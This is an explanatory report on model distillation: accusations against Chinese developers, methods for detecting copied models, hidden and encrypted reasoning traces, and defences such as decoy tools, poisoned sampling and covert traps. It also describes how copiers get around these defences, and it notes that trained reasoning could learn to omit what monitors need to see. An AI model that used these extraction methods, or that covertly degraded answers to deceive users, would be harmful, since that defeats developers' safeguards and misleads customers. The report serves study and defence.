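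China's commerce ministry replied the next day. It called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, add that the advisory offered no evidence. The advisory lists targets and methods, but readers can't verify them from the list. The ministry's reply defends distillation in general but does not address the alleged false accounts and forwarded customers, which other developers' routine use of distillation cannot excuse.

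### Double standards and self-interest

Lambert makes a similar distinction from the American side. *The Distillation Panic*, by the blogger bayesiansapien (2026), summarises an essay in which Lambert calls "distillation attacks" a dangerous term. Lambert argues that it lumps a standard training method together with abuses such as false identities and tricks for extracting hidden reasoning. Lambert worries that the confusion has spread to bills in Congress, an executive order and scrutiny of American companies that build on Chinese models.

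American developers do learn from Chinese ones. The commerce ministry said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and at least one clearly has. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the later training of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Sequoia, an investment firm, stresses that this was lawful because Kimi is an open model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of theirs. The alleged Chinese copying of American models used much the same training technique, but without permission and with deception. Sequoia concludes, awkwardly for American policy, that an American company may be able to learn from Claude legally only through a Chinese model that allegedly copied it.

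American developers also suspect one another. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had used its coding tools in breach of its terms. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard industry practice. Whether such use is copying depends on its purpose. A developer could ask the same programming questions to compare two models or to collect answers for training one of them, and Anthropic's records might look the same in both cases.

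The accusers also have something to gain. Lawfare reports that in a letter to lawmakers about Alibaba, Anthropic urged the United States to "penalize bad behavior" by Chinese developers and pointed out that Alibaba has American investors and a New York listing. Penalties would weaken a competitor whose models are often cheaper or free. That is a reason to want better evidence, but it does not make the accusation false, because a company whose model really had been copied through 151 million exchanges would ask for the same penalties.

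### How much copying explains a rival's progress

The volumes are large enough to matter. Using Lambert's figure of a million exchanges per data set, MiniMax collected enough for 13 data sets and Alibaba enough for about 150, though DeepSeek's total in Anthropic's February count was less than a sixth of what one data set needs. Anthropic writes that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains in programming, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it has not published the size of those gains.

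OpenAI published a narrower experiment in November 2026. It trained student models on programming and defensive security tasks, and those given exact reasoning traces did better than those given only summaries (summarised in O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). The result helps to explain why copiers go to such trouble to extract reasoning. But the experiment compared two kinds of copied material, so it doesn't show how much worse a Chinese model would be without either.

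Sceptics agree that copying helps but dispute how much. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that text from the best models gives a new model an efficient start in reasoning, especially when developers add it fairly early in training. Beren thinks progress after that depends mainly on other work, and that Chinese companies would not suffer greatly if they lost access to those models. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, prefers to call most of today's distillation "synthetic data", meaning training material that a model has generated, which makes copying a rival one of several sources of material. Lambert adds that open models are now strong enough to act as teachers, which weakens the claim that a good open model must have learned from Claude or GPT.

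CNAS sees a larger danger because gains from copying build on one another. A Chinese developer that distils each new American generation keeps what it has learned, and may soon use the improved model to speed up its own research. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If models speed up research a lot, even modest copying could matter a good deal later. A ban on copying would also come too late to remove the earlier gains.

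One case suggests that a developer can match a rival's model without distilling it. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivals Claude Mythos at hacking. Mythos is not open to the general public, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil it. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu collected solutions to security challenges from another American developer's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. So unless Anthropic missed an attack on Mythos, Zhipu matched its hacking ability through its own training and with help from other models. Distillation of those other models may still have contributed a lot to the result.

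### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can verify very little of the evidence about accounts. When Anthropic exposed a network of fake dating apps in its September report, it published internet domains and a network address that other investigators could look up. It published no such list for its distillation cases, so anyone who wants to test those accusations independently has to examine the models instead.

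Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, developed a method for this. The group includes a researcher at OpenAI, which has an interest in the result. The method compares a suspect model, S, with an earlier version of the same model, R. For a candidate teacher's answer y to a prompt x, let ℓ(x, y) be the average loss per token, which is the training loss described earlier divided by the number of tokens. The score is the amount by which that loss has fallen:

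f = ℓ_R(x, y) − ℓ_S(x, y)

A large fall means that the later version predicts this teacher's text much better than the earlier one did, as it would after training on that text. Invented figures show why the comparison matters:

| Candidate teacher | Loss under earlier version | Loss under later version | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The large change in loss between the versions points to A. Someone who looked only at the later version would choose B because its text has the lower loss, but that text was already easy to predict in the earlier version.

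Rawat and colleagues trained 24 student models on the outputs of three known teachers and kept the 19 that improved. They then tried to identify each student's teacher from four candidates, so random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. When they used only the loss of the student's later version, they identified one teacher in 29% of cases and never identified the other two. When they also compared it with the earlier version, they were right every time. They then applied the method to models already in circulation and found that the best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B was DeepSeek's R1, which suggests that Chinese developers learn from one another as well as from Americans.

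These tests were easier than the disputed cases. Each student had one teacher and learned from it in the last stage of training, whereas the companies in Anthropic's report allegedly used several teachers and many kinds of data. The method needs the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to each token, which outsiders can usually get only if the weights are public. It also works best when the suspect model can be compared with an earlier version that wasn't trained on the teacher's outputs. If Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on Claude's reasoning, as Anthropic claims, 3.5 would be a poor baseline for testing 3.6.

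Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, test for copying without an earlier version of the suspect model. They train two sets of comparison models, one on a teacher's reasoning and the other only on reference answers, and check which set the suspect resembles. In a small trial, the test caught every distilled model at a threshold set to wrongly flag about 2% of independent ones. At that rate, someone who tested 50 innocent models would expect to accuse one. The trial used small models, and training realistic comparison models for a leading system would cost far more.

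Outsiders can also question a model and look for telltale behaviour. Researchers who did this with Chinese models found signs consistent with distillation, but one of them, Joachim Schaeffer, told The Stack in *Stolen valor* that there was "no proof". Even a perfect test of the finished model could not show how traces of Claude got there. They might come from false accounts, bought transcripts, an open model that had learned from Claude, or answers that Claude's users posted online.

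## Withholding a model's reasoning

Developers can seldom prove what a rival trained on, so they also try to deny it the most useful training material. They sell a model's answers but withhold its reasoning traces. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini among the models that return only a summary of their reasoning.

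### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

Take the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. A copier might obtain the teacher's response in either of these forms:

| What the copier gets | Text |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 47 |
| Reasoning trace and answer | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, which makes 53. But that counts numbers such as 15 twice. There are 6 multiples of 15, so the total is 53 − 6 = 47. Check with 1 to 15: 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, and the list 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15 does have 7 numbers. Answer: 47. |

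Training on the bare answer makes the student more likely to answer 47 to this question, but does not help it work out how many numbers from 1 to 200 are divisible by 4 or 6. The trace shows how to answer both questions, by counting each set, subtracting the overlap and testing the method on a smaller case. For the second question, this gives 50 + 33 − 16 = 67.

Small steps are also easier to learn than a leap to the answer. Suppose that a student has a 1% chance of producing 47 straight away, but a 90% chance of getting each of four steps right if it writes them out:

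Chance of a correct answer in four steps = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) calls reasoning traces "an especially rich training signal" because they show the student model how to break a problem down. Each step in a trace adds its own terms to the training loss, so the student learns the steps separately and can reuse them in many other problems.

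Reasoning can greatly improve a model's performance. On the 2024 papers of a difficult American school mathematics contest, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while its later o1, the company's first reasoning model, solved 74% with a single attempt at each. Copying reasoning traces saves a rival time and money, but it is not essential. o1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without a stronger model to copy, and a rival with enough computing power can do the same.

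### From hidden traces to encrypted copies

OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024 without showing users its raw reasoning. The launch announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gives a safety reason first. OpenAI might one day want to monitor the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating the user. This would work only if the model could reason freely, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to follow its content rules, and it did not want users to see uncensored reasoning. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". It admitted that the decision had disadvantages, and tried to make up for some of them by training o1 to repeat useful ideas in its answers and by showing a summary of the reasoning.

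In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other developers from training on reasoning that OpenAI had paid to develop. He was "not at all happy" with the decision to withhold it. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, adds that software developers who used o1 paid for every token of reasoning but at first did not get even a summary of it.

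OpenAI needs less secrecy to keep reasoning traces useful for monitoring than to prevent copying. If users could read the traces, OpenAI would come under pressure to train out unpleasant passages, and the model might learn to omit the thoughts that monitors need to see. OpenAI could avoid this and still show traces to a few outside auditors in confidence. To prevent copying, it has to withhold them from anyone who might train on them or pass them on, which could be almost any customer.

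Anthropic now withholds its models' reasoning in much the same way. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, explains that a separate model summarises the reasoning and that no display setting returns the raw trace. For models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the API sends the summary by default. From Opus 4.7 onwards, customers get no readable reasoning unless they ask for the summary. Anthropic says the main benefit of leaving it out is that the answer starts to arrive sooner.

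Hiding the trace creates a practical difficulty in long tasks. A customer's software sends the whole conversation back to the API with each new request, and Claude works better if its earlier reasoning comes too. Anthropic solves this with an encrypted copy:

1. Claude reasons and answers. The API returns the answer with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which Anthropic calls a signature.
2. The customer's software stores the signature and sends it back with the next request.
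3. Anthropic's servers decrypt it, and Claude continues from its earlier reasoning.

The customer holds the encrypted reasoning but cannot read it, because only Anthropic has the key. Copiers still got past earlier versions of these protections. OpenAI says that in the campaign it disclosed in September 2026, they did so without breaking the encryption.

### The defences of 2026

Anthropic described its first set of defences in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude. It had built classifiers to recognise distillation, including attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning, and tools to detect many accounts acting together. It had also tightened identity checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that copiers used most often to open false accounts. It said it was developing further safeguards to make Claude's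 outputs less useful for copying without worsening the service for legitimate customers.

Copiers could easily replace a banned account and use the new one to continue conversations they had already collected, including the encrypted reasoning.

Anthropic then made more of its refusals explicit. On Claude Fable 5 and several later models, a request to include the model's internal reasoning in the text of an answer may get a refusal labelled "reasoning_extraction". Honest customers can see from the label why the request failed, and the guide directs them to the summary instead. Copiers can see the label too, which has the drawbacks of visible blocks described earlier.

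With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a rule called preserved thinking. When a customer sends encrypted reasoning back, the API checks that the system prompt, available tools and earlier messages are the same as when Claude produced the reasoning. If anything has changed, the API returns an error, unless the customer has chosen to have the affected reasoning removed. In that case, Claude answers without it and the API reports which parts it dropped. In its help page *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic presents the rule as a protection against distillation but accepts that customers have legitimate reasons to change a conversation.

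Anthropic applied the rule in stages. It covers every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on Fable 5.1 and three other models it covers only accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. Copiers with older accounts could therefore avoid the check for a time by staying on the older models.

On some models, only the account that produced the encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, can use it, which makes conversations from banned accounts less valuable. Anthropic also prevents many weaker models from reading a stronger model's reasoning. For example, Opus 5.5 cannot read reasoning from Fable 5.1. Anthropic says its concern is that the weaker models have weaker safeguards.

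OpenAI announced similar measures on 20 November. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a layered approach that combines model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. According to O'Shei, OpenAI's classifiers look for leaked reasoning in what a model sends to outside tools, and its API automatically drops protected reasoning if someone has edited an earlier message. Anthropic's API returns an error by default in the same situation, so its customers are more likely to notice that something has changed.

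### What the results measure

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence that the new methods cut the data harvested by copiers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the company's equivalent figure, that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted had become "10 to 100 times lower". The range is wide, since copiers who had been extracting a billion tokens a week would still get anywhere from 10 million to 100 million.

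The count can include only extraction that Anthropic detects. If copiers switched to methods that it doesn't recognise, its figures would fall even if the copying continued. Suppose that copiers extracted 100 million tokens a week before the change and Anthropic detected 90% of them. Afterwards it detects 9 million, a fall of 90%. If it now detects only 30% of the extraction, the true fall is smaller:

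Tokens still extracted = 9 million ÷ 0.3 = 30 million

True fall = 1 − 30/100 = 70%

Outsiders cannot test the claim without knowing the starting volume, the period and the share of copying that went undetected, and even Anthropic can only estimate that share. Copiers had also had little time to adapt to the rule, because the first accounts under preserved thinking were six weeks old when Anthropic published its results.

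Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%, and customers may still have to pay for a request that it wrongly blocks. Even that low rate can affect many people if copying is rare. Suppose that 1,000 in every million requests come from copiers, that a classifier catches 90% of those, and that it wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest:

Copying requests blocked = 1,000 × 0.9 = 900

Innocent requests blocked = 999,000 × 0.001 = 999

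Slightly more than half of the blocked requests would be innocent. The proportion would be lower if copying made up a larger share of the traffic.

An average false-positive rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. Researchers who test a model send many similar prompts in bulk, much as copiers do. If their tests made up 1% of innocent requests but accounted for all the false positives, the 0.1% average would mean that the developer blocked 10% of their requests, while ordinary users might never notice a problem.

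O'Shei reports that in an internal OpenAI test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower rate, 12,000 attempts would still be expected to succeed 24 times, and a copier could reuse any technique that worked.

The two companies' figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic's figures describe real copiers but leave out those it missed. OpenAI knows how all its test attacks turned out, but it can test only attacks its staff thought of. Libon and colleagues argue that a defence is meaningful only against a clearly specified attacker. They want developers to state how many requests the attacker can make, how many different prompts it has, and what the API allows it to send and receive. They point out that in related areas of machine learning, defences that did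 well against fixed attacks later failed against attackers who adapted to them.

Hiding the exact trace may also be less useful than these figures imply. In experiments with small student models, Javaheri and colleagues found that showing only summaries may not stop copying once the copier trains its model further with reinforcement learning.

### How covert the practice is

Withholding reasoning is mostly an open defence. OpenAI announced its policy when it released o1, and Anthropic documents preserved thinking in detail, including the error message. Both companies keep their classifiers' exact rules secret, but that alone does not make a defence covert.

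Some ways of withholding reasoning are harder to notice. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that it summarised the model's reasoning between tool uses. Another measure is public but easy to miss in use. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a technical guide with the same title as the help page, the API can leave out reasoning that came from an account no longer in good standing. The request still succeeds, and Claude answers without that reasoning. A field in the API's response lists what was dropped, but software that doesn't check it may pass on a weaker answer without anyone knowing why.

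Users also cannot check whether a summary is faithful to the trace. In the counting problem, a summary might say that Claude counted the multiples of each number and corrected for the overlap. The user would see the same words if Claude had guessed 47 and then written a justification. The model that writes the summary could also mistakenly leave out a doubt or a wrong turn that the user needed to know about.

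Even the full trace is imperfect evidence, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. OpenAI argued for monitoring o1's reasoning on the assumption that the trace was faithful and legible. Readers of a summary depend on both that assumption and the quality of the summary.

Claude Code saves a record of each session on the user's computer. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening these records to inspect the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text. Anthropic had not concealed the arrangement, which its documentation explained, but a customer who had not read that page could easily have mistaken the on-screen summary for the reasoning itself.

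### The cost to customers and researchers

Anthropic charges customers for every token of a model's reasoning, even when it shows them only a summary or nothing. At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, a request that produces 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer costs $0.42 for output, of which $0.40 is for the hidden reasoning. Customers can see how many tokens they were charged for but cannot verify the count.

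O'Shei, a software developer, objects more strongly to the loss of control over AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. O'Shei concedes that the trace isn't fully reliable, but says it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. An owner who can read the trace may be able to stop the agent before it deletes something important, instead of discovering the problem afterwards.

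The encryption also makes the software harder to build and run. Programs that shorten old messages, insert reminders or change the available tools in the middle of a task may need rewriting to comply with preserved thinking. A customer who removes a password or personal data from a conversation must also remove all the reasoning that follows it, so Claude has to continue without that reasoning. On 23 January 2026, a fault made some requests fail because of invalid signatures. Anthropic's incident notice, *Elevated errors* (2026), advised customers not to mix traffic between Anthropic's own service and those of Amazon and Google. More than two hours later, Anthropic announced that it had fixed the problem for new requests.

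Outside researchers have trouble measuring models behind classifiers. In independent tests of Fable 5, Anthropic's safeguards diverted some tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5 passed 22.0% of tasks overall, just behind GPT-5.5 at 24.0%, but only 17.6% of the diverted tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, an education company, concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's abilities directly. Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, so results might soon be out of date, and testing without the classifiers would describe a model that the public cannot use. Safeguards in general cause this problem, and classifiers against distillation add to it because they are meant to detect the kind of traffic such tests produce.

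Auditors who want to know why a model behaved badly face a similar obstacle. They can examine its answers and actions, but they see only a summary of its reasoning, written by another of the developer's models. The developer can still monitor the full trace, which was OpenAI's main safety argument for hiding it, but outsiders have to trust the company to look for problems and report what it finds.

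The developers reply that copying is itself a safety problem. Anthropic argues that copied models could be dangerous in biology and cybersecurity if they lack safeguards to match their abilities. It also says that encrypted reasoning can contain private information that the owner of a conversation cannot see, and that tying the reasoning to an account helps to protect this information if the conversation leaks. Anthropic has tried to reduce the burden on programmers with guides, new tools for shortening conversations and the option to drop reasoning when a check fails. Keeping conversations unchanged can also lower customers' costs, because the API can reuse text that it has already processed.

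These are good reasons to keep traces from copiers, but they don't require developers to withhold traces from everyone else. McCanna reported that customers could get the full reasoning under an enterprise agreement, which suggests Anthropic was willing to trust some customers with it. A similar agreement could give auditors and researchers access, although the developer would still choose who received it.

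## Decoys and altered outputs that spoil a copy

A developer that withholds reasoning gives copiers less material to train on. It can also plant decoys so that the material they collect makes the copy worse. The best-known use of decoys became public by accident.

### Fake tools in Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, Chaofan Shou, a user of Claude Code, noticed that Anthropic had accidentally included the program's readable source code in the download. Anthropic withdrew the package, but copies had already spread. The programmer alex000kim read the code and found a setting named ANTI_DISTILLATION_CC.

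The setting concerns the tools Claude needs to open a file or run a test. The software around Claude supplies tool definitions, short texts that give each tool's name, purpose and required inputs. For example, a tool called read_file might take a file's location and return its contents. When Claude needs a file, it writes a call to read_file, and the customer's software carries out the call and sends the contents back with the next request.

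With the setting on, Claude Code's requests included "fake_tools", an instruction for Anthropic's server to add definitions of non-existent tools to the system prompt. Because the server adds the decoys, the leaked program, which runs on the customer's computer, does not contain them. If one decoy described a tool called check_licence, for example, Claude might call it before editing a file. If a copier then recorded the session and trained a student model on it, the student would become more likely to call check_licence, a tool that its own customers do not have.

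The code shows that Anthropic built this defence, but not whether Anthropic ever turned it on, for how many customers, or whether any rival's model learned from a decoy. The defence could run only if four conditions held at once: the setting was included in that build, the customer was using Claude Code from the command line, the request went straight to Anthropic rather than through another cloud provider, and a remote switch was on. Libon and colleagues cite the fake tools as a defence already in production, but their source is alex000kim's post. They also describe how Claude Code summarised text between tool uses, but according to the post, the code limited that feature to Anthropic's own staff.

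Copiers could easily avoid the decoys. Requests sent through another cloud provider never triggered them, and anyone else could delete the instruction before it reached Anthropic. alex000kim thought a serious copier would find the workarounds in about an hour of reading the source, and that Anthropic's real protection was probably legal. Even without the leak, a copier that checked its own recordings could have found a field named "anti_distillation" in every affected request.

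### Choosing words that harm a student

Researchers have designed decoys that are part of the answer itself. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, changed how a teacher model picks each word. A model normally draws its next token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Their method tilts those probabilities towards tokens that would harm a student:

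P(w) = (1/Z) × exp[ (1/τ) log p(w) + λΔ(w) ]

Here p(w) is the teacher's own probability for token w, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Δ(w) is a harm score, λ sets its weight, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When λ is zero, the teacher behaves normally.

The developer does not know which student a rival will train, so it calculates the harm score with a smaller model of its own, called a proxy:

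1. It measures the proxy's loss on problems that it wants to protect, and finds the direction, g, in which changing the proxy's weights, θ, would raise that loss fastest.
2. It makes a second copy of the proxy and moves its weights a small distance, ε, in that direction. This copy is now slightly worse at the problems.
3. It compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each possible next token:

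Δ(w) = [log p(w; θ + εg) − log p(w; θ)] / ε

The score is positive if the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does. Training on that token would push a student's weights in the same bad direction. This comparison lets the developer estimate the effect of every possible token without training a model on each one.

Suppose the teacher is solving the earlier counting problem and has just written "That counts 15 twice, so we must". It has three possible next words, and τ is 1. The harm scores are invented.

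| Next word | Teacher's probability | Harm score | Probability with λ = 1 | Probability with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| subtract | 60% | −0.5 | 32% | 12% |
| remove | 30% | +0.5 | 44% | 46% |
| add | 10% | +1.0 | 24% | 42% |

For "subtract" with λ = 1, the calculation is 0.6 × e^(−0.5) = 0.364, divided by 1.130, the total for all three words. The shift from "subtract" to "remove" does not harm the reader. But "add" makes the answer wrong, and its probability rises from 10% to 24%, then to 42%.

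Savani and colleagues tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems, using a DeepSeek teacher with 7 billion weights, and a Qwen proxy and a Llama student with 3 billion each. They compared it with making the teacher's choices more random, which also spoils its traces. Randomness pushed the student below its score before distillation only when it cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%. Antidistillation sampling had the same effect on the student while the teacher still got 70% right.

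The accuracy figure does not capture all of the damage. In one sample, the problem asked how much a painter had earned in a month. The teacher's output repeated the word "fiber", stated that its main role was to provide XML-RPC requests (a way for programs to call one another), and then gave the correct total of $1,200. A test that marks only the final answer would count this as a success, so *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers should also measure whether the reasoning is fluent and usable.

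### Copiers who clean their data

The student in that experiment trained on whatever the teacher returned. Libon and colleagues repeated the test with the same three models and 5,231 school arithmetic problems, but assumed the copier would make a little more effort. They considered only settings where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy. At those settings, the original method reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%.

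Deleting repeated passages from the traces alone raised the student above its undistilled score at all these settings, without any further requests. The copier then asked again whenever an answer was wrong, averaging two requests per problem, and recovered almost all the lost accuracy at the three mildest settings. Starting each answer with the word "First" added about five percentage points, because a sensible opening made the rest less garbled. DeepSeek's API lets customers supply the start of an answer, but Anthropic removed this option from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards.

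Honest customers also ask again after a wrong answer. If the teacher is right 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, a customer needs 1/0.7, or about 1.4, requests on average for each correct answer. Libon and colleagues argue that a fair test should allow the copier at least as many. A stronger defence makes honest customers retry more often, so by that standard the test should also allow the copier more attempts.

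Further training can remove the damage that cleaning leaves behind. Javaheri and colleagues distilled a very small Qwen model from poisoned traces and then trained it by reinforcement learning, as a serious developer probably would. When the poisoning was mild or moderate, cutting the teacher's accuracy by 10% or 30%, the students ended up almost as good as one that had learned from clean traces, and better than one trained by reinforcement learning alone. Lasting harm appeared only when the poisoning cut the teacher's accuracy by 86%, which meant the student was simply learning from a very bad teacher. The researchers doubt that a developer would accept even the 10% loss. They tested only small models on mathematical tasks, so the effects of poisoning might last longer in other conditions.

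### Wrong answers, rewording and missing steps

Simpler alterations do not need a proxy. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine versions, using 10,000 prompts, a Qwen teacher with 14 billion weights and a Qwen student with 7 billion. The table gives the strongest version of each type. The last column shows how much of the teacher's accuracy in mathematics an honest customer would lose.

| Alteration | Student's mathematics score | Student's programming score | Customer's loss in mathematics |
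|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | none |
| Heavy rewording | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 24% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 13% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 84% |

Jiang concludes that altering outputs is generally not enough to prevent distillation. When the teacher model gave wrong answers to 30% of prompts, the student model's mathematics score fell by 1.2 percentage points, while the teacher's accuracy for customers fell by almost a quarter. The student's conversation rating, however, fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10.

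Some features of the test favoured the copier. The student was already a capable model, so part of its score came from abilities it already had, and it belonged to the same family as the teacher. But the copier did not try to filter out bad answers.

The result for removed working also looks odd, because the teacher's score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Jiang's program took the working out of finished responses, which should have left the final answers unchanged. The program may have lost or damaged many correct answers. If so, the student did poorly partly because of bad answers, not only because of missing steps.

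Rewording can work better when it is designed to harm a student. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues rewrote finished traces to make them harder to learn from in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026). Their students' accuracy on one general knowledge test fell to about 10%, close to random guessing. Another method changed only 30 tokens per trace and had little effect.

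### Making the damage harder to notice

A copier who notices spoiled data can clean it or throw it away. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by deleting sentences from the teacher model's reasoning trace instead of corrupting them. Their method finds sentences that the model's attention keeps returning to later in the trace, and first removes those that express doubt, make a plan or check a result. The edit comes after the teacher has finished, so the final answer stays the same. Students trained on the edited traces did worse as the method removed more sentences.

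The next table compares this with antidistillation sampling on competition mathematics. A separate model rated the traces for coherence, fluency and completeness. Perplexity measures how poorly another model predicts the text, and the table gives it as a multiple of the figure for unaltered traces.

| Traces | Teacher's accuracy | Quality rating | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 54.7% | 4.62 | 1.00 |
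| Antidistillation sampling, weakest setting | 53.8% | 4.44 | 1.02 |
| Antidistillation sampling, strongest setting | 40.2% | 2.97 | 1.02 |
| Up to 5 sentences deleted | 54.7% | 4.34 | 1.24 |
| Up to 30 sentences deleted | 54.7% | 2.56 | 2.75 |

On these two measures, deletion is easier to notice than the weakest sampling. Hartman and colleagues put more weight on how closely the altered traces match the originals in wording and meaning, and deletion does better on that measure. But a copier never sees the originals, so it cannot make that comparison. Their stronger evidence is that antidistillation sampling left about 600 repeated tokens in an average trace, which a simple filter can find. Asking four times and keeping the longest response helped a copier against the sampling method but not against deletion.

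Deleting sentences from the reasoning has a drawback that the accuracy column doesn't show. A customer who reads a sentence such as "Wait, I made a mistake" knows where to be careful. Without it, the reasoning looks more certain than it was.

In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) alter only the answers of users whom a classifier has flagged, so most customers are unaffected. They change the model's internal activity as it writes to push it into one of four styles: terse notes, dense jargon, a digression on an unrelated subject, or a wrong attempt followed by a correction. Most of the final answers remain correct. They call this a "covert trap" because the copier keeps paying for data and finds out only after training that it works poorly as training data.

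The trap had a moderate effect. On school arithmetic, three students lost roughly 9 to 11% of their accuracy and a stronger one lost 6 to 7%. With the digressions alone, one student lost up to 32%. But a copier could undo the damage by having another model rewrite the answers in plain language. Some of the strangest styles then became especially good training material, perhaps because their long answers contained more detail.

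The trap also works only with a very good classifier. Students performed clearly worse only when at least 75% of their training answers were altered. At 50% or less, they did about as well as students trained on clean data, so a copier that kept half of its accounts undetected would lose little. If the classifier flagged a customer by mistake, that customer would pay for digressions and dead ends without knowing why, which is a form of silent degradation.

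### Repeating answers across accounts

Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, leave every individual answer as it would have been and instead make the answers repeat themselves across accounts. A model uses random numbers to pick its tokens, and these come from a starting value called a seed. The same question with the same seed gives the same answer. Their method controls the seed:

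1. The developer sorts incoming questions into groups with similar meanings.
2. It counts how many questions each account has asked in each group.
3. It works out the seed from the group and the count.

A customer with one account gets a new seed for every question and cannot tell the answers from normal ones. But when 50 accounts each ask their first question in a group, they all get the same seed, and similar questions produce similar answers. A copier that spreads its work over many accounts to avoid notice therefore buys much the same material many times.

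The mathematics is simplest for a model that writes without any prompt. With n independent examples, the gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. A copier with K accounts that make T requests each normally has n = KT. If all the accounts receive the same outputs, it has only n = T, and the gap is larger by a factor of √K:

Normal examples = 50 × 20,000 = 1,000,000

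Different examples with shared seeds = 20,000

Increase in the gap = √50 ≈ 7

The effect on language models was smaller because real questions differ. Diao and colleagues used a Qwen teacher with 397 billion weights, far larger than the teachers in the other experiments.

| Student | Test | Before distillation | After normal distillation | With shared seeds | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
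| Llama-3.1-8B | School arithmetic | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | School arithmetic | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Competition mathematics | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Competition mathematics | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Programming | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

The copier kept more than half of the benefit in every case, even though the experiment favoured the defence by putting ten wordings of each question to the teacher. A copier with a more varied list of questions would get fewer repeats. Diao and colleagues accept that a copier might also work out the groups and keep similar questions within one account. The copier could test for the method by sending just one question from two new accounts to see whether the answers matched word for word.

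Honest users lose little, except for researchers who test a model from many accounts. They would see less variety than the model really produces. Diao and colleagues recommend giving these researchers a separate channel without shared seeds, which would mean telling them that the defence exists.

### Who loses most from a spoiled answer

Jiang says the general difficulty is that customers and copiers want the same thing from an answer. A student model can learn from an answer that stays correct and informative, but a developer that damages the answer to prevent this also harms its customers.

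Customers may well suffer more. A copier can check many of its answers and discard the wrong ones, while a customer usually asks because the answer is unknown. Suppose that a developer falsifies 300 of every 1,000 answers, and that the copier's checks catch 95% of the false ones and keep all the good ones:

Share of false answers that the customer receives = 300/1,000 = 30%

Share left in the copier's data = 15/(700 + 15) ≈ 2%

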